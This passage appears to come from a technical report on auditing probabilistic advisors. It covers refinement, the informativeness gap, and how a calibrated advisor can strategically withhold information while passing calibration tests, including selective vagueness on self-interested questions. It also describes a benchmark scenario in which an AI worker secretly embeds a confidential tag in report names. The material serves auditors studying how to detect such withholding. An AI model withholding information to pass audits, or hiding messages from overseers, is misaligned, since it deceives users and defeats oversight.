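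Sufficiency doesn't depend on the labels a forecaster uses. The advisor that announces 33% on its 5% days and 67% on its 95% days is sufficient for the truthful advisor, and vice versa. When A is sufficient for B and both are calibrated, so that their labels can't mislead, DeGroot and Fienberg say that A is at least as refined as B.

The idea goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, who compared experiments in the early 1950s. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) uses a version for forecasts, in which a calibrated forecaster A dominates a calibrated forecaster B if users of A do at least as well on average as users of B in every decision problem. If A is at least as refined as B, then A dominates B, because a user of A could run the randomising rule, act on the result, and do exactly as well as a user of B. Blackwell's theorem adds the converse,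 that if A dominates B, some randomising rule turns A's forecasts into B's.

### How much a blurred forecast loses

Bröcker has an equation for what blurring costs. Let $f$ be the finer forecast on a given day and $g$ the coarser one, both calibrated, and suppose that $g$ is the average of the finer forecasts on the days when the coarser forecaster announces $g$. Then

$$\text{resolution of } f - \text{resolution of } g = \mathbb{E}[d(g,f)],$$

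where $d(g,f)$ is the divergence from section 2, the extra expected loss from announcing $g$ when the probability is $f$.

The derivation is the same as for the resolution term in section 2, except that it treats each group of days with the same coarse forecast separately and uses $g$ in place of the base rate.

For the market advisor, the coarse forecast differs from the truthful one by 10 percentage points on eight days in nine and by 80 points on the remaining, switched days. The expected Brier divergence is $\frac{8}{9}\times 0.10^2 + \frac{1}{9}\times 0.80^2 = 0.08$, which matches the withheld information found by subtracting scores. Nearly nine-tenths of this loss comes from the switched days. The expected logarithmic divergence is 0.224 nats, which also matches the earlier result (own calculations).

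The more refined of two calibrated forecasters does at least as well as the other under every proper score, because the divergence of a proper score is never negative. Under a strictly proper score, it does better unless the two are equally refined. When an auditor compares the truthful advisor with the coarse one, the choice of proper score can therefore change the size of the gap but cannot put the coarse one ahead.

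The equation requires the coarse forecast to be a blurred version of the fine one on the same days, and refinement alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a second forecaster also announces 15% or 85% and is calibrated, but uses separate evidence, so that its errors are independent of the truthful advisor's once the outcome is fixed. The truthful advisor is still more refined, since it could imitate the second forecaster's statistics. But when the truthful advisor announces 95% and the second forecaster 15%, the probability of High given both is 77%, so the less refined forecaster adds information. The average squared difference between their forecasts is 0.127, well above the 0.08 difference in resolution (own calculations). An auditor who measured withheld information by that average would overstate it by more than half.

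### Forecasters that neither order nor score can settle

Many pairs of calibrated forecasters cannot be ranked by refinement. Suppose the base rate is 50%. Forecaster A announces 0% in a fifth of cases and 62.5% in the rest, while forecaster B announces 24% in half of cases and 76% in the other half. Both are calibrated, but the two common scores, Brier and logarithmic, rank them in opposite orders (own calculations).

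| | Variance of forecasts | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0% or 62.5% | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.529 |
| B: 24% or 76% | 0.0676 | 0.1824 | 0.551 |

B has the better Brier score, but A has the better logarithmic score. If either were more refined, every proper score would rank them the same way, so neither is. Which one is sharper also depends on the measure, because B's forecast distributions have lower average variance and A's have lower average Shannon entropy. Bröcker thought it plausible that the ranking of such forecasters would depend on the score, as it does here.

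The disagreement is between users. In a decision like whether to carry an umbrella, taking a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary gives a loss of $t$, and going without one when the event happens gives a loss of $1-t$. The user takes the precaution whenever the forecast is above $t$. The table shows the average loss at several values of $t$ (own calculations).

| Threshold $t$ | Loss with A | Loss with B |
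|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| 24% | 0.072 | 0.120 |
| 40% | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.120 |
| 62.5% | 0.1875 | 0.120 |
| 80% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A user with a threshold of 10% benefits from A, which identifies a fifth of the cases as safe, but not from B, because they would take precautions every time. A user who picks the more likely outcome has a threshold of 50% and does better with B, being wrong 24% of the time instead of 30% with A. A is better for thresholds below 40%, and B is better between 40% and 76%. Above 76%, users never take precautions with either forecaster.

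The refinement loss under a proper score is a weighted average of these losses over all thresholds. The weight at threshold $t$ is $-e''(t)$, minus the second derivative of the entropy. For the Brier score the weight is 2 everywhere, so B has the lower refinement loss because its advantage at middle thresholds is larger. For the logarithmic score the weight is $1/(t(1-t))$, which is about five times as large at a threshold of 5% as at 50%, enough for A's advantage at low thresholds to give it the lower loss. Choosing a score therefore means choosing how much decisions at each threshold count. An auditor who knows that an advisor's users mostly guard against rare disasters has a reason to prefer the logarithmic score, or to compute the loss at those users' thresholds.

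The losses also give a complete test of refinement. Define

$$W(t) = \mathbb{E}[\max(t-p,\,0)],$$

the average amount by which the forecasts fall below $t$. (Feng and colleagues call this the super-cumulative distribution function and write it as the integral of the forecasts' cumulative distribution.) For a calibrated forecaster, the loss in the umbrella-type decision is $t(1-\bar y) - W(t)$. Blackwell's results imply that A is at least as refined as B exactly when $W_A(t) \ge W_B(t)$ at every threshold. An auditor can plot the two curves, and if they cross, neither forecaster is more refined.

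Among the forecasters at least as refined as both of two calibrated forecasters, there is always a least refined one, called their join. Feng and colleagues construct it by taking the higher of the two curves at each threshold. For A and B, the join forecasts 0% in a fifth of cases, 40% in three-tenths and 76% in half, with a Brier score of 0.163 (own calculation). If an auditor learned that an advisor had produced both A's forecasts and B's from one body of evidence, the advisor's best forecasts from that evidence would have to be at least as refined as the join. Their Brier score could be no higher than 0.163, so even the better of the two sets withheld information that would have lowered its score by at least 0.019.

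### The informativeness gap

Refinement either ranks two forecasters or fails to, and even when it ranks them it doesn't measure the difference. Feng and colleagues supply a measure. The informativeness gap of A over B is the largest average advantage that A's users have over B's users in any decision problem of a fixed scale:

$$\mathrm{InfoGap}[A,B] = \sup \big(\mathrm{Payoff}[A] - \mathrm{Payoff}[B]\big).$$

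On the fixed scale, whether the event happens changes the user's payoff from each action by at most 1. Without this limit, doubling the stakes would double the gap. The users take the forecasts at face value, choosing the action that would be best if the announced probability were correct.

For calibrated forecasters, searching over all decision problems reduces to searching over one threshold:

$$\mathrm{InfoGap}[A,B] = 2\max_t \big(W_A(t) - W_B(t)\big).$$

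For each action, the user's expected payoff is a straight line in the forecast $p$, with a slope between −1 and 1. The user picks the highest line, so the resulting payoff is a convex curve. Feng and colleagues show that the largest advantage always occurs with a V-shaped curve, which has slope −1 up to some threshold $t$ and slope 1 after it. This curve arises when the user must buy or sell, at price $t$, a contract that pays 1 if the event happens. Buying has expected payoff $p-t$ and selling $t-p$, so the better choice earns $|p-t|$. Since $|p-t| = 2\max(t-p,0) + p - t$, and calibrated forecasts of the same event have the same average, only the average of the first term can differ between calibrated forecasters.

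In the running example, the gap of the truthful advisor over the coarse one is 0.10 (own calculation). At a price of 50%, a trader earns an average of 0.45 per contract with the truthful forecasts and 0.35 with the coarse ones. The difference is the same at every price from 15% to 85% and shrinks outside that range. The gap of the coarse advisor over the truthful one is zero, as it must be when one calibrated forecaster is more refined than another.

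For A and B, both gaps are positive. A's largest advantage is 0.096, at a price of 24%, and B's is 0.135, at 62.5% (own calculations). The gaps show how large each advantage can be and who would benefit from it, but they don't resolve the disagreement between A and B.

The definition also covers forecasters who aren't calibrated, but for them the gap measures how users fare when they believe the forecasts, rather than how much information the forecasts contain. The advisor that rounds its 5% and 95% to 0% and 100% has a gap of 0.10 over the coarse advisor, because users with moderate thresholds benefit from its extra knowledge. The coarse advisor has a gap of 0.05 over the rounding one, because users with thresholds below 5% or above 95% act on false certainty (own calculations). This second gap disappears if the auditor first relabels the rounded forecasts as 5% and 95%. An auditor looking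 for withheld information should therefore recalibrate both forecasters before computing the gap, and leave the forecasts unchanged only when studying what happens to users who believe them.

An auditor can estimate the gap without sorting forecasts into bins. For each forecaster and each price $t$, the auditor records $t-y$ on every day when the forecast is at or below $t$ and 0 on every other day, then takes the average. In a simplified form of the paper's expression, the estimated gap is twice the largest difference between the two forecasters' averages at any one price. Feng and colleagues prove that, when cases are independent, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many cases. In short records, the largest difference partly reflects luck, so two equally good forecasters will usually show positive gaps in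 both directions.

### A limit on any such measure

Feng and colleagues prove that no measure that compares all pairs of forecasters, calibrated or not, can have three desirable properties at once. Completeness means the measure is small whenever the gap is small, soundness means it is large whenever the gap is large, and continuity means it changes only slightly when the forecasts change slightly.

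In their counterexample, one forecaster always announces 50% and is calibrated. Another announces 50.1% half the time and 49.9% the other half, but the event never happens after a forecast of 50.1% and always happens after one of 49.9%. Although the two sets of forecasts are almost identical, a trader facing a price of 50% breaks even with the first forecaster and loses 0.5 on every contract with the second, because the trader always buys when the contract will be worthless and sells when it will pay.

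The example depends on the second forecaster being grossly miscalibrated. Among calibrated forecasters, moving every forecast by at most 0.1 percentage points changes $W(t)$ by at most 0.001 at any threshold, so the informativeness gap changes by at most 0.002 (own calculation). The impossibility result is therefore mainly a reason not to compare forecasts at face value.

### Tests on language models

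Feng and colleagues tested the gap on four language models released in 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. The models gave probabilities for ten kinds of event. Some were about rain, taken from public weather records, and the others were about the price of Bitcoin between October 2024 and November 2025. Each kind of event was used to compare six pairs of models, for a total of 60 comparisons.

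They first asked how often the gap shows which model is better. Exact dominance, where one of the two gaps is zero, was rare. They then called two models comparable if the smaller gap was within some tolerance, so that one model was never much worse than the other. With a tolerance of 0.05, more than 80% of the pairs were comparable, and with 0.10 nearly all were. At 0.10, the larger gap also exceeded the tolerance in almost 60% of pairs, giving a clear preference for one model.

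These tolerances are loose for an auditor. The market advisor's mixing creates a total gap of 0.10, so an auditor using a tolerance of 0.10 would treat the truthful and coarse advisors as interchangeable.

Two cases show what the gap adds to standard measures. The calibration error in the table is the average absolute difference between forecast and observed frequency, not the squared difference used in section 2.

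| Event | Model | Brier score | Calibration error | Gap over the other model | Threshold of largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on a single day | Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 | 65% |
| Rain on a single day | Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 | 23% |
| Bitcoin up by $100 | Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 | 66.7% |
| Bitcoin up by $100 | GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 | 36.7% |

For rain, Gemini has the better Brier score, but Qwen has the lower calibration error. For Bitcoin, the models are practically tied on both measures. In each case the gap is much larger in Gemini's favour, but which model is better for a user depends on the threshold at which they act. Gemini is better for someone who acts on rain only when it is fairly likely, while Qwen is better for someone who acts at a 23% chance.

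The results are weak evidence about which model's forecasts contain more information. Three of the four Brier scores in the table are worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get, and the calibration errors are very large. Miscalibrated probabilities add a lot of error for users who take the forecasts at face value, and the gap between the models includes that error. Recalibrating the models could shrink or reverse the gap.

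Feng and colleagues also tested six standard recalibration methods, fitting each on 45% of the data and testing it on the other 55%. They measured the gap of the original forecasts over the recalibrated ones, which is the most that any user could lose from the change. Several methods often left some users worse off, even though all six are designed to reduce calibration error. With temperature scaling, which makes all the forecasts more or less extreme by adjusting a single number, the loss exceeded 0.05 in nearly half the cases. With histogram binning, which replaces the forecasts in each bin with one frequency, the loss exceeded 0.05 in roughly 30%. A method that fits a smooth curve before binning did best. Penalizing the gap during fitting reduced the harm, most clearly for temperature scaling.

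Temperature scaling never merges two different forecasts, so it does not change resolution (own reasoning). It caused losses only by moving forecasts across users' thresholds in the wrong direction. An advisor's forecasts can likewise differ greatly from someone else's even when both contain the same information.

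## How an advisor can withhold information and stay calibrated

The market advisor knows whether the chance of High is 5% or 95%, announces 15% or 85%, and passes every calibration test. This example, from Jain and Perchet, is one case of their general model, which they use to work out how vague a calibrated advisor can be and how much it gains from being vague.

### The test and the penalty

In the model, the advisor announces a probability each day, a user acts on it, and both then see the outcome. The advisor knows the process behind the outcomes, so it can compute the true probability for the day from what has happened before. The user doesn't know the process or the advisor's strategy and has only the record of past announcements and outcomes.

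Before acting, the user runs the calibration test from section 1 on the advisor's record so far. If the advisor passes, the user picks the action that would be best if the forecast were right. If the advisor fails, the user ignores the forecast and the advisor incurs a fixed penalty $c$ for that day. For a financial analyst, the penalty could be the commission lost when an investor stops buying. The user starts using the forecasts again as soon as the record passes.

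The advisor's goal is to maximize its long-run average payoff, which depends on the outcomes and the user's actions. Its interests may differ from the user's.

The test's margin of error has to shrink to zero over time, but not so fast that a truthful advisor keeps failing. After one day, even a truthful forecast of 80% looks badly wrong, because the event has happened either 100% or 0% of the time. The penalty $c$ also has to be large. Jain and Perchet require $c > (1+\sqrt{2})L$, where $L$ bounds the size of the advisor's payoffs. With a small penalty, an advisor might choose to fail occasionally, because it can time its failures to make the days on which it passes more favourable to it. They prove that this gain is at most proportional to the number of failures, so a large enough penalty outweighs it.

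### Which forecasts pass

In the long run, the event happens on 15% of the days when a calibrated advisor announces 15%. Because the advisor can't foresee outcomes any better than the true probabilities allow, the event's long-run frequency on those days also equals the average of their true probabilities. That average must therefore be 15%, and the same holds for every other number the advisor announces.

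Suppose the true probability is $p_i$ on a share $\lambda_i$ of days, and on a share $G_{ij}$ of those days the advisor announces $f_j$. If it announces $f_j$ on a share $\nu_j$ of all days, then

$$\nu_j = \sum_i \lambda_i G_{ij} \quad\text{and}\quad \nu_j f_j = \sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i\, G_{ij}.$$

A distribution of forecasts that satisfies these equations is a mean-preserving contraction of the distribution of true probabilities, which means it has the same average and is no more spread out. Jain and Perchet prove that a calibrated advisor's long-run forecasts always form such a contraction (or a limit of them, if it uses infinitely many values). Conversely, they prove that an advisor can produce any contraction with finitely many values and stay calibrated. To do so, it looks at the true probability each day and draws its forecast at random with the chances $G_{ij}$. In section 3's terms,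 the truthful forecasts are at least as refined as any other calibrated forecasts.

The proof assumes that the process is stationary, so its statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and ergodic, so long-run averages are the same in every run. It also assumes that the true probability takes only finitely many values. The market example meets all three conditions.

Calibration therefore limits exaggeration but not vagueness. The market advisor can't keep announcing 0% or 100% and stay calibrated, because no mixture of 5% and 95% days averages to either. But it can stay calibrated by announcing the true 5% or 95% each day, 50% every day, or anything in between.

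### What the advisor gains

An advisor that chooses among these contractions faces a problem that economists call Bayesian persuasion, after a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. The persuader commits in advance to a rule that turns whatever it learns into messages, and it can choose a rule that gives different cases the same message. The audience knows the rule and draws the correct conclusion from each message, so the persuader can't mislead it about what a message means.

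*Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) gives an example in which a platform earns 1 whenever a customer buys a product. A quarter of the products are good. The customer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 1 from buying a bad one, so without information they never buy. If the platform reveals which products are good, it sells a quarter of them all. It sells more if it labels all the good products and a third of the bad ones "50% likely to be good". Half of all products then have the label, half of those are good, and the customer is just willing to buy. Sales double, and the customer's average gain falls from 0.25 to zero (own calculation).

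The hard part is normally the commitment. Once customers trust the label, the platform has a reason to put it on more bad products, and customers who expect this won't trust the label to begin with. In Jain and Perchet's model the calibration test solves this problem for the advisor, because a label it overuses stops matching the frequencies. Their main theorem is that the advisor's best long-run payoff equals the persuasion value,

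$$\max_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{f\sim Q}[u(f)],$$

where $Q$ ranges over the mean-preserving contractions of the true probabilities and $u(f)$ is the advisor's expected payoff when it announces $f$ and the user believes it. So an advisor under a strict calibration test does as well as one that could bind itself publicly to any rule it liked. Jain and Perchet leave open which tests would make truthful forecasting the best strategy.

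Guo and Shmaya find a similar result in a one-off game, where there is no record to test. Their platform incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ times the average distance between the probability it states and the true probability given that statement. In the product example, with distance measured as the difference in probability, each extra bad product that gets the label adds $\lambda/2$ to the penalty. The platform refrains from labelling extra bad products only if the customer buys a labelled product with probability at most $\lambda/2$. Its payoff therefore rises with $\lambda$, as $\lambda/4$, until $\lambda = 2$. For $\lambda \geq 2$, the customer always buys and the platform earns the full persuasion value of 1/2. The customer gains nothing on average at any value of $\lambda$ (own calculation).

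In older models where lying is penalized, the sender has to name a state, such as "good" or "bad", and can avoid the penalty only by revealing everything, so heavy penalties lead to full disclosure. A sender that states probabilities can avoid the penalty just by being calibrated, even if it withholds information. An auditor who suspects withholding and raises the penalty for miscalibration may therefore only make the sender more credible.

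In practice, the penalties for miscalibration may be too weak even to keep an advisor calibrated. The property site Redfin defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes that Guo and Shmaya followed in Cook County, Illinois, in March 2018, 53.1% had an accepted offer within two weeks.

### The platform's choice

Counting days confirms that the market advisor's best strategy is calibrated. The advisor treats one day in nine, chosen at random, as the opposite kind. Over 1,800 typical days, this gives the following counts (own calculations).

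| | Days with a true chance of 5% | Days with a true chance of 95% | Total | Share High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked 15% | 800 (40 High) | 100 (95 High) | 900 (135 High) | 15% |
| Marked 85% | 100 (5 High) | 800 (760 High) | 900 (765 High) | 85% |

To put numbers on the platform's trade-off between its reputation and the time users spend on it, Jain and Perchet assume that a user keeps gathering information there until they are 95% sure of High or of Low. A forecast of 95% therefore leaves them nothing to do. The platform's payoff from announcing $f$, for $f$ between 5% and 95%, is

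$$u(f) = \kappa_1\big[\ell(0.95) - \ell(f)\big] + \kappa_2\,(f-0.5)^2, \qquad \ell(f) = (2f-1)\ln\frac{f}{1-f}.$$

The bracket measures the information the user still lacks, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are the weights on engagement and reputation. Forecasts of 15% and 85% are best only if $\kappa_2$ is about 12.8 times $\kappa_1$. With $\kappa_1 = 1$ and $\kappa_2 = 12.8$, the platform's average daily payoffs are as follows (own calculations).

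| Announcements | From engagement | From reputation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% or 95% | 0 | 2.592 | 2.592 |
| 15% or 85% | 1.436 | 1.568 | 3.004 |
| always 50% | 2.650 | 0 | 2.650 |

How much the platform withholds depends on the weight it gives reputation relative to engagement. If that ratio is below 8, the platform does best by announcing 50% every day. As the ratio rises above 8, its best forecasts become steadily more precise, and above about 27.6 it does best by disclosing everything it knows (own calculations). Whether an advisor withholds information under a calibration test therefore depends on its other interests.

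Jain and Perchet show that an advisor can always do at least as well, and sometimes better, if the user drops the calibration test and learns from experience instead, choosing the action that has worked best so far after each announcement. In their example, the advisor uses one label for days with a 20% chance and another for days with an 80% chance, then swaps the labels halfway through. The user is slow to unlearn the old meanings, and the advisor's average payoff is 28/11 (about 2.55), compared with at most 2 under the calibration test. The advisor would fail that test, because the observed frequency for each label drifts towards 50% after the swap (own observation).

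### Passing without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra showed, as mentioned in section 1, that a forecaster that knows nothing about the process generating the outcomes can also pass a calibration test. If the forecaster were told the true probability of the outcome each day, it could announce the nearest number on a fine grid and stay calibrated to within the grid's spacing. Because it has such a reply to every probability, a theorem of Blackwell's on repeated games guarantees a strategy that works without being told the probabilities, provided the forecaster may randomise.

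Jain and Perchet use the same theorem to work out what an advisor that doesn't know the process can earn. In a market like the one in the example, it can guarantee roughly the payoff from always announcing the base rate, which is 2.650 with the weights above. An advisor that knows the process can get 3.004 by withholding some of its information. If it forecasts truthfully, it gets only 2.592, which is less than it could get without knowing the process (own calculations).

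### Withholding and honest ignorance leave the same record

In section 1, no test could tell the withholder's record from that of the honest advisor with a faulty feed. The same problem can arise with any calibrated withholder whose private evidence is new each day.

Suppose the advisor's private probability $q$ is a fresh draw each day from a fixed distribution, unrelated to earlier days, and the event then happens with probability $q$. A withholding advisor picks its announcement $f$ using only $q$ and chance, in proportions that keep it calibrated. For any number $a$ that it uses,

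$$P(f=a,\ y=1) = P(f=a)\,a, \qquad P(f=a,\ y=0) = P(f=a)\,(1-a),$$

and the days are independent of each other. The private probability has dropped out.

An honest advisor with poorer evidence might see a clue each day that justifies a probability of $a$, with the same chance $P(f=a)$ as before, and announce that probability. Its records would obey the same two equations, and its days would also be independent, so the two advisors would produce any given record with the same probability.

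A test of the record that flags the withholder 90% of the time will therefore also flag the honest advisor 90% of the time. An auditor who initially thinks withholding is twice as likely as ignorance will still think so after a million forecasts (own derivation).

The argument needs four premises:

- The private probabilities are independent from day to day, so past outcomes are no help in forecasting today's.
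- The withholder's announcement depends only on today's private probability and on chance.
- The auditor sees only forecasts and outcomes.
- An honest advisor could plausibly have had the poorer evidence.

The running example violates the independence assumption because the chance of High depends on the previous day's state. An auditor could sort the days by that state and find the better forecasts without help (see section 1).

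This still doesn't prove intent, but it makes the honest explanation less believable. That explanation now requires an advisor that relies on its faulty feed and ignores the published outcomes, since an honest advisor that read them would forecast 5% and 95% however bad its feed was. If the advisor's advantage came from private evidence that was new each day, reading the outcomes would not help, and the honest explanation would be as believable as deliberate withholding.

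The premise about the announcement can fail too. Suppose the platform is vaguer on days when its advertising rates are high, and the auditor knows the rates. An honest advisor could match that record only if its evidence happened to be worse on exactly those days, which is possible but much harder to believe.

### Rounding, noise, silence and selective withholding

Mixing up the days is one way to coarsen a forecast. To compare it with others, suppose an advisor's private probability is equally likely to be 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, independently each day. The base rate is 50%. Each policy in the table is calibrated (own calculations).

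| What the advisor does | Brier score | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|
| Announces its private probability | 0.1675 | 0 |
| Rounds by merging neighbours into 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% | 0.1700 | 0.0025 |
| Rounds to 25% or 75% | 0.1875 | 0.0200 |
| Adds noise: swaps in a random one of the ten values one day in ten, then corrects for calibration | 0.1832 | 0.0157 |
| Stays silent one day in ten, at random (scored as 50%) | 0.1758 | 0.0083 |
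| Announces 90% on both 85% and 95% days | 0.1680 | 0.0005 |
| Announces 50% on the 1% of questions that affect its own interests | 0.1683 | 0.0008 |

Rounding is easy to see because the advisor uses only a few numbers. The noisy advisor here still uses ten different values, so counting them doesn't reveal the noise. An auditor might detect it by asking the same question twice, unless the advisor makes sure to give the same answer each time.

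When an advisor sometimes stays silent, its score depends on how the auditor treats the silent days. If the auditor leaves them out, an advisor that is silent at random still scores 0.1675, but one that is silent whenever its probability is 45% or 55% scores 0.1475, which is better than the advisor that always answers (own calculation). The auditor can avoid rewarding this selective silence by treating silence as another forecast, with a probability equal to the event's frequency on the silent days.

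Selective withholding worsens the score least and can matter most. An advisor that gives the same forecast on its 85% and 95% days is useless to someone who acts only when the probability is above 92%, although merging those days worsens the Brier score by just 0.0005. The advisor that goes vague on 1% of questions is almost as hard to notice. Even an auditor who knew that the best possible score was 0.1675 would need about 230,000 independent forecasts before the shortfall reached twice its standard error (own calculation). Scoring the sensitive questions separately would quickly show that the advisor had no resolution on them, but the auditor would have to know which questions they were, and the advisor could still say that it knew nothing about them.

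### What rounding cost human forecasters

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how rounding affects real forecasts. They wanted to know whether intelligence analysts lose anything by writing "likely" or "with moderate confidence" when they could give a number. Their data came from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a given date.

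Friedman and colleagues divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins, rounded every forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and recomputed the Brier scores. A seven-bin scale roughly matches the verbal scales analysts use, a three-bin scale matches low, medium and high confidence, and a two-bin scale matches phrases like "we judge that". The table gives the mean percentage increase in the Brier score across questions, with the median in brackets.

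| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters (the top 2% each year) | 0.093 | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

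Skilled forecasters lose far more information from the same rounding, because their forecasts contain more of it. An AI advisor that knows more than its users might expect would likewise remove more information by rounding than they would guess from their own experience.

The largest percentage increases should be read with care, because superforecasters were often nearly certain and right, so their original scores were tiny and even a small increase is a large percentage. Rounding to midpoints also adds calibration error to the loss of resolution. Someone who correctly gives an event a 2% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.0196. Rounding that forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0725, an increase of 270% (own calculation), although a user could undo much of the damage by learning how often events in the lower bin happen. An advisor that coarsens its forecasts while staying calibrated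 avoids the added calibration error. Friedman and colleagues report that their findings also held when they rounded to the average forecast in each bin.

Rounding can improve scores. Among all forecasters, moving the most extreme forecasts towards the middle improved the median score by 0.5%, as one would expect if many of those forecasts were overconfident. People also round without being asked to. Almost half of all the forecasts were multiples of 10%, and another quarter were other multiples of 5%, so round numbers alone are poor evidence that an advisor is hiding something.

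### Coarsening meant to help the user

Some designers make an AI system's output coarser for the user's sake. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, look at people who must combine an AI system's risk score with their own judgement and do it badly. ("Calibrated" in their title means that the designer has tuned the cut-off points. It doesn't refer to matching frequencies.)

Suppose a loan officer puts too little weight on the AI system's score. The officer sees a 55% chance of repayment and refuses a loan that they should approve. If the officer learns only that the score is above 50%, the message also covers all the higher scores, so it may be strong enough to change their mind. The coarser message contains less information but leads to the right decision more often. Dreyfuss and Hoong prove that showing the full score is best for a user who combines information correctly.

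They tested the idea on 150 loan specialists, who reviewed simplified versions of real applications and earned a $0.10 bonus for each correct decision. Some saw no AI output, some saw the full score, and others saw only whether the score was above a cut-off of 30%, 50% or 70%. According to their theory, the best cut-off was approximately 50%. Specialists who saw the 50% signal were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the full score, and 6 points more accurate than those with no AI help. They also decided about 7% faster than those with the full score. When the specialists could choose, over half preferred a yes-or-no signal or no AI help to the full score.

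It is unclear how far this carries over. In the experiment, the specialists had no useful information that the AI system lacked, so following the system more closely was bound to help. Dreyfuss and Hoong also cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which people checked facts with AI help and coarsening the score brought no benefit over showing it in full.

An auditor who saw only the yes-or-no signals and the repayments couldn't tell this designer from one with something to hide. But in Dreyfuss and Hoong's model, the designer shares the user's goals and announces the coarsening rule in advance. Such a designer can also keep the full scores and show them to the auditor, who can then measure directly how much information the users didn't get.

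## Why no score shows that a forecast is fully informative

An auditor cannot tell how much an advisor left out without knowing what the best possible forecast would have scored. In the market example that score is 0.0475, which we know only because the example states how the market works. An auditor of a real advisor has no such description of the process being forecast.

### The best score from a stated body of information

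A benchmark for full informativeness requires a stated body of information, such as yesterday's state of the market. Let $q$ be the probability of the event given that information. The best forecast is always $q$, and its expected score is $\mathbb{E}[e(q)]$, which for the Brier score is $\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty*, call such a body of information an information level, and argue that calibration only has a meaning relative to one. If $p$ is the announced forecast and $f$ is how often the event follows it, they show that for any proper score

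$$\text{expected score} = \mathbb{E}[d(p,f)] + \mathbb{E}[d(f,q)] + \mathbb{E}[e(q)].$$

The first term is the calibration error and the last is the benchmark. The middle term, called grouping, is the loss from giving the same number to cases that the information could have distinguished. Under a strictly proper score, the grouping term is zero only if $f = q$ in every case. For the market advisor that mixes its days, it equals the 0.08 of withheld information from section 3.

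An auditor can estimate the calibration error because $p$ and $f$ both come from the record. The grouping term needs $q$, which doesn't.

The uncertainty term can't serve as the benchmark, because it is only the score a forecaster would get by always forecasting the base rate. Resolution doesn't show how much more the forecaster could have improved on that score. A score of zero is the right target only if the information determines every outcome, so that $q$ is always 0 or 1.

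### The same outcomes at five information levels

*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial worlds in which hidden facts fix every outcome, but the probability given the visible facts is known exactly. In one world, an AI worker files reports under names that include a random 16-letter identifier. Half the time, the worker secretly writes a confidential one-letter tag into the identifier, at a position that depends on the type of report. The question is whether the worker did this for a given report.

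Suppose the auditor knows the rule and knows that the tag is one of $m$ letters. If the worker wrote the tag in, the letter at the critical position is certain to be one of the $m$. If it didn't, a random letter falls among them with probability $m/26$. When the letter does fit, the probability that the worker wrote the tag in is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1+m/26} = \frac{26}{26+m},$$

and when it doesn't fit, the probability is zero. Dai and colleagues report the lowest possible error rates for the three middle rows below. The other figures are own calculations.

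| What the auditor knows | Probability if the letter fits | Lowest error rate | Best Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the tag | 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| The tag is in a range of 8 letters | 76.5% | 0.145 | 0.111 |
| The tag is in a range of 4 letters | 86.7% | 0.074 | 0.064 |
| The exact tag | 96.3% | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| What the worker actually did | 0% or 100% | 0 | 0 |

(The last range in each partition has only two letters, which the error rates and scores take into account.)

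The reports and the outcomes are the same in every row, and the best forecast in each row is perfectly calibrated. A Brier score of 0.111 is the best possible for someone who knows only the range of 8 letters, but someone who knows the exact tag could have avoided more than four-fifths of that loss.

### Events that happen once

The auditor cannot observe an event's own probability, only a single outcome of 0 or 1, so comparing each forecast with that probability is not a way to avoid choosing an information level. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, discuss two ways of giving an individual probability a meaning, and neither gives the auditor a number to compare with the forecast.

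One way to define a borrower's own probability of default is to sort borrowers into types and use the default rate within each type. But a self-employed borrower aged 30 belongs to several types, and 4% of 30-year-olds might default while 9% of the self-employed do. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between such groups the reference-class problem. Each rate is the correct probability given the information it uses, and we have no more reason to treat one as this borrower's own probability than the other. Using narrower groups doesn't help because, as Dwork and colleagues point out, modern data describe people in such detail that each person may be the only member of their type, and then the frequency is just the outcome.

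The other way is to imagine that each case has a true probability and that its outcome is drawn from it. These probabilities may all be zeros and ones, and Dwork and colleagues note that outcomes alone can't reveal whether they are. Suppose the market advisor announces 15% or 85% each day, and the days are independent. In one world, a chance process makes the market High with exactly the announced probability. In another, hidden facts have already fixed each day's outcome, but the High days are scattered as if that same chance process had picked them. Both worlds produce any given record with the same probability, yet the best possible expected Brier score is 0.1275 in the first and 0 in the second (own derivation).

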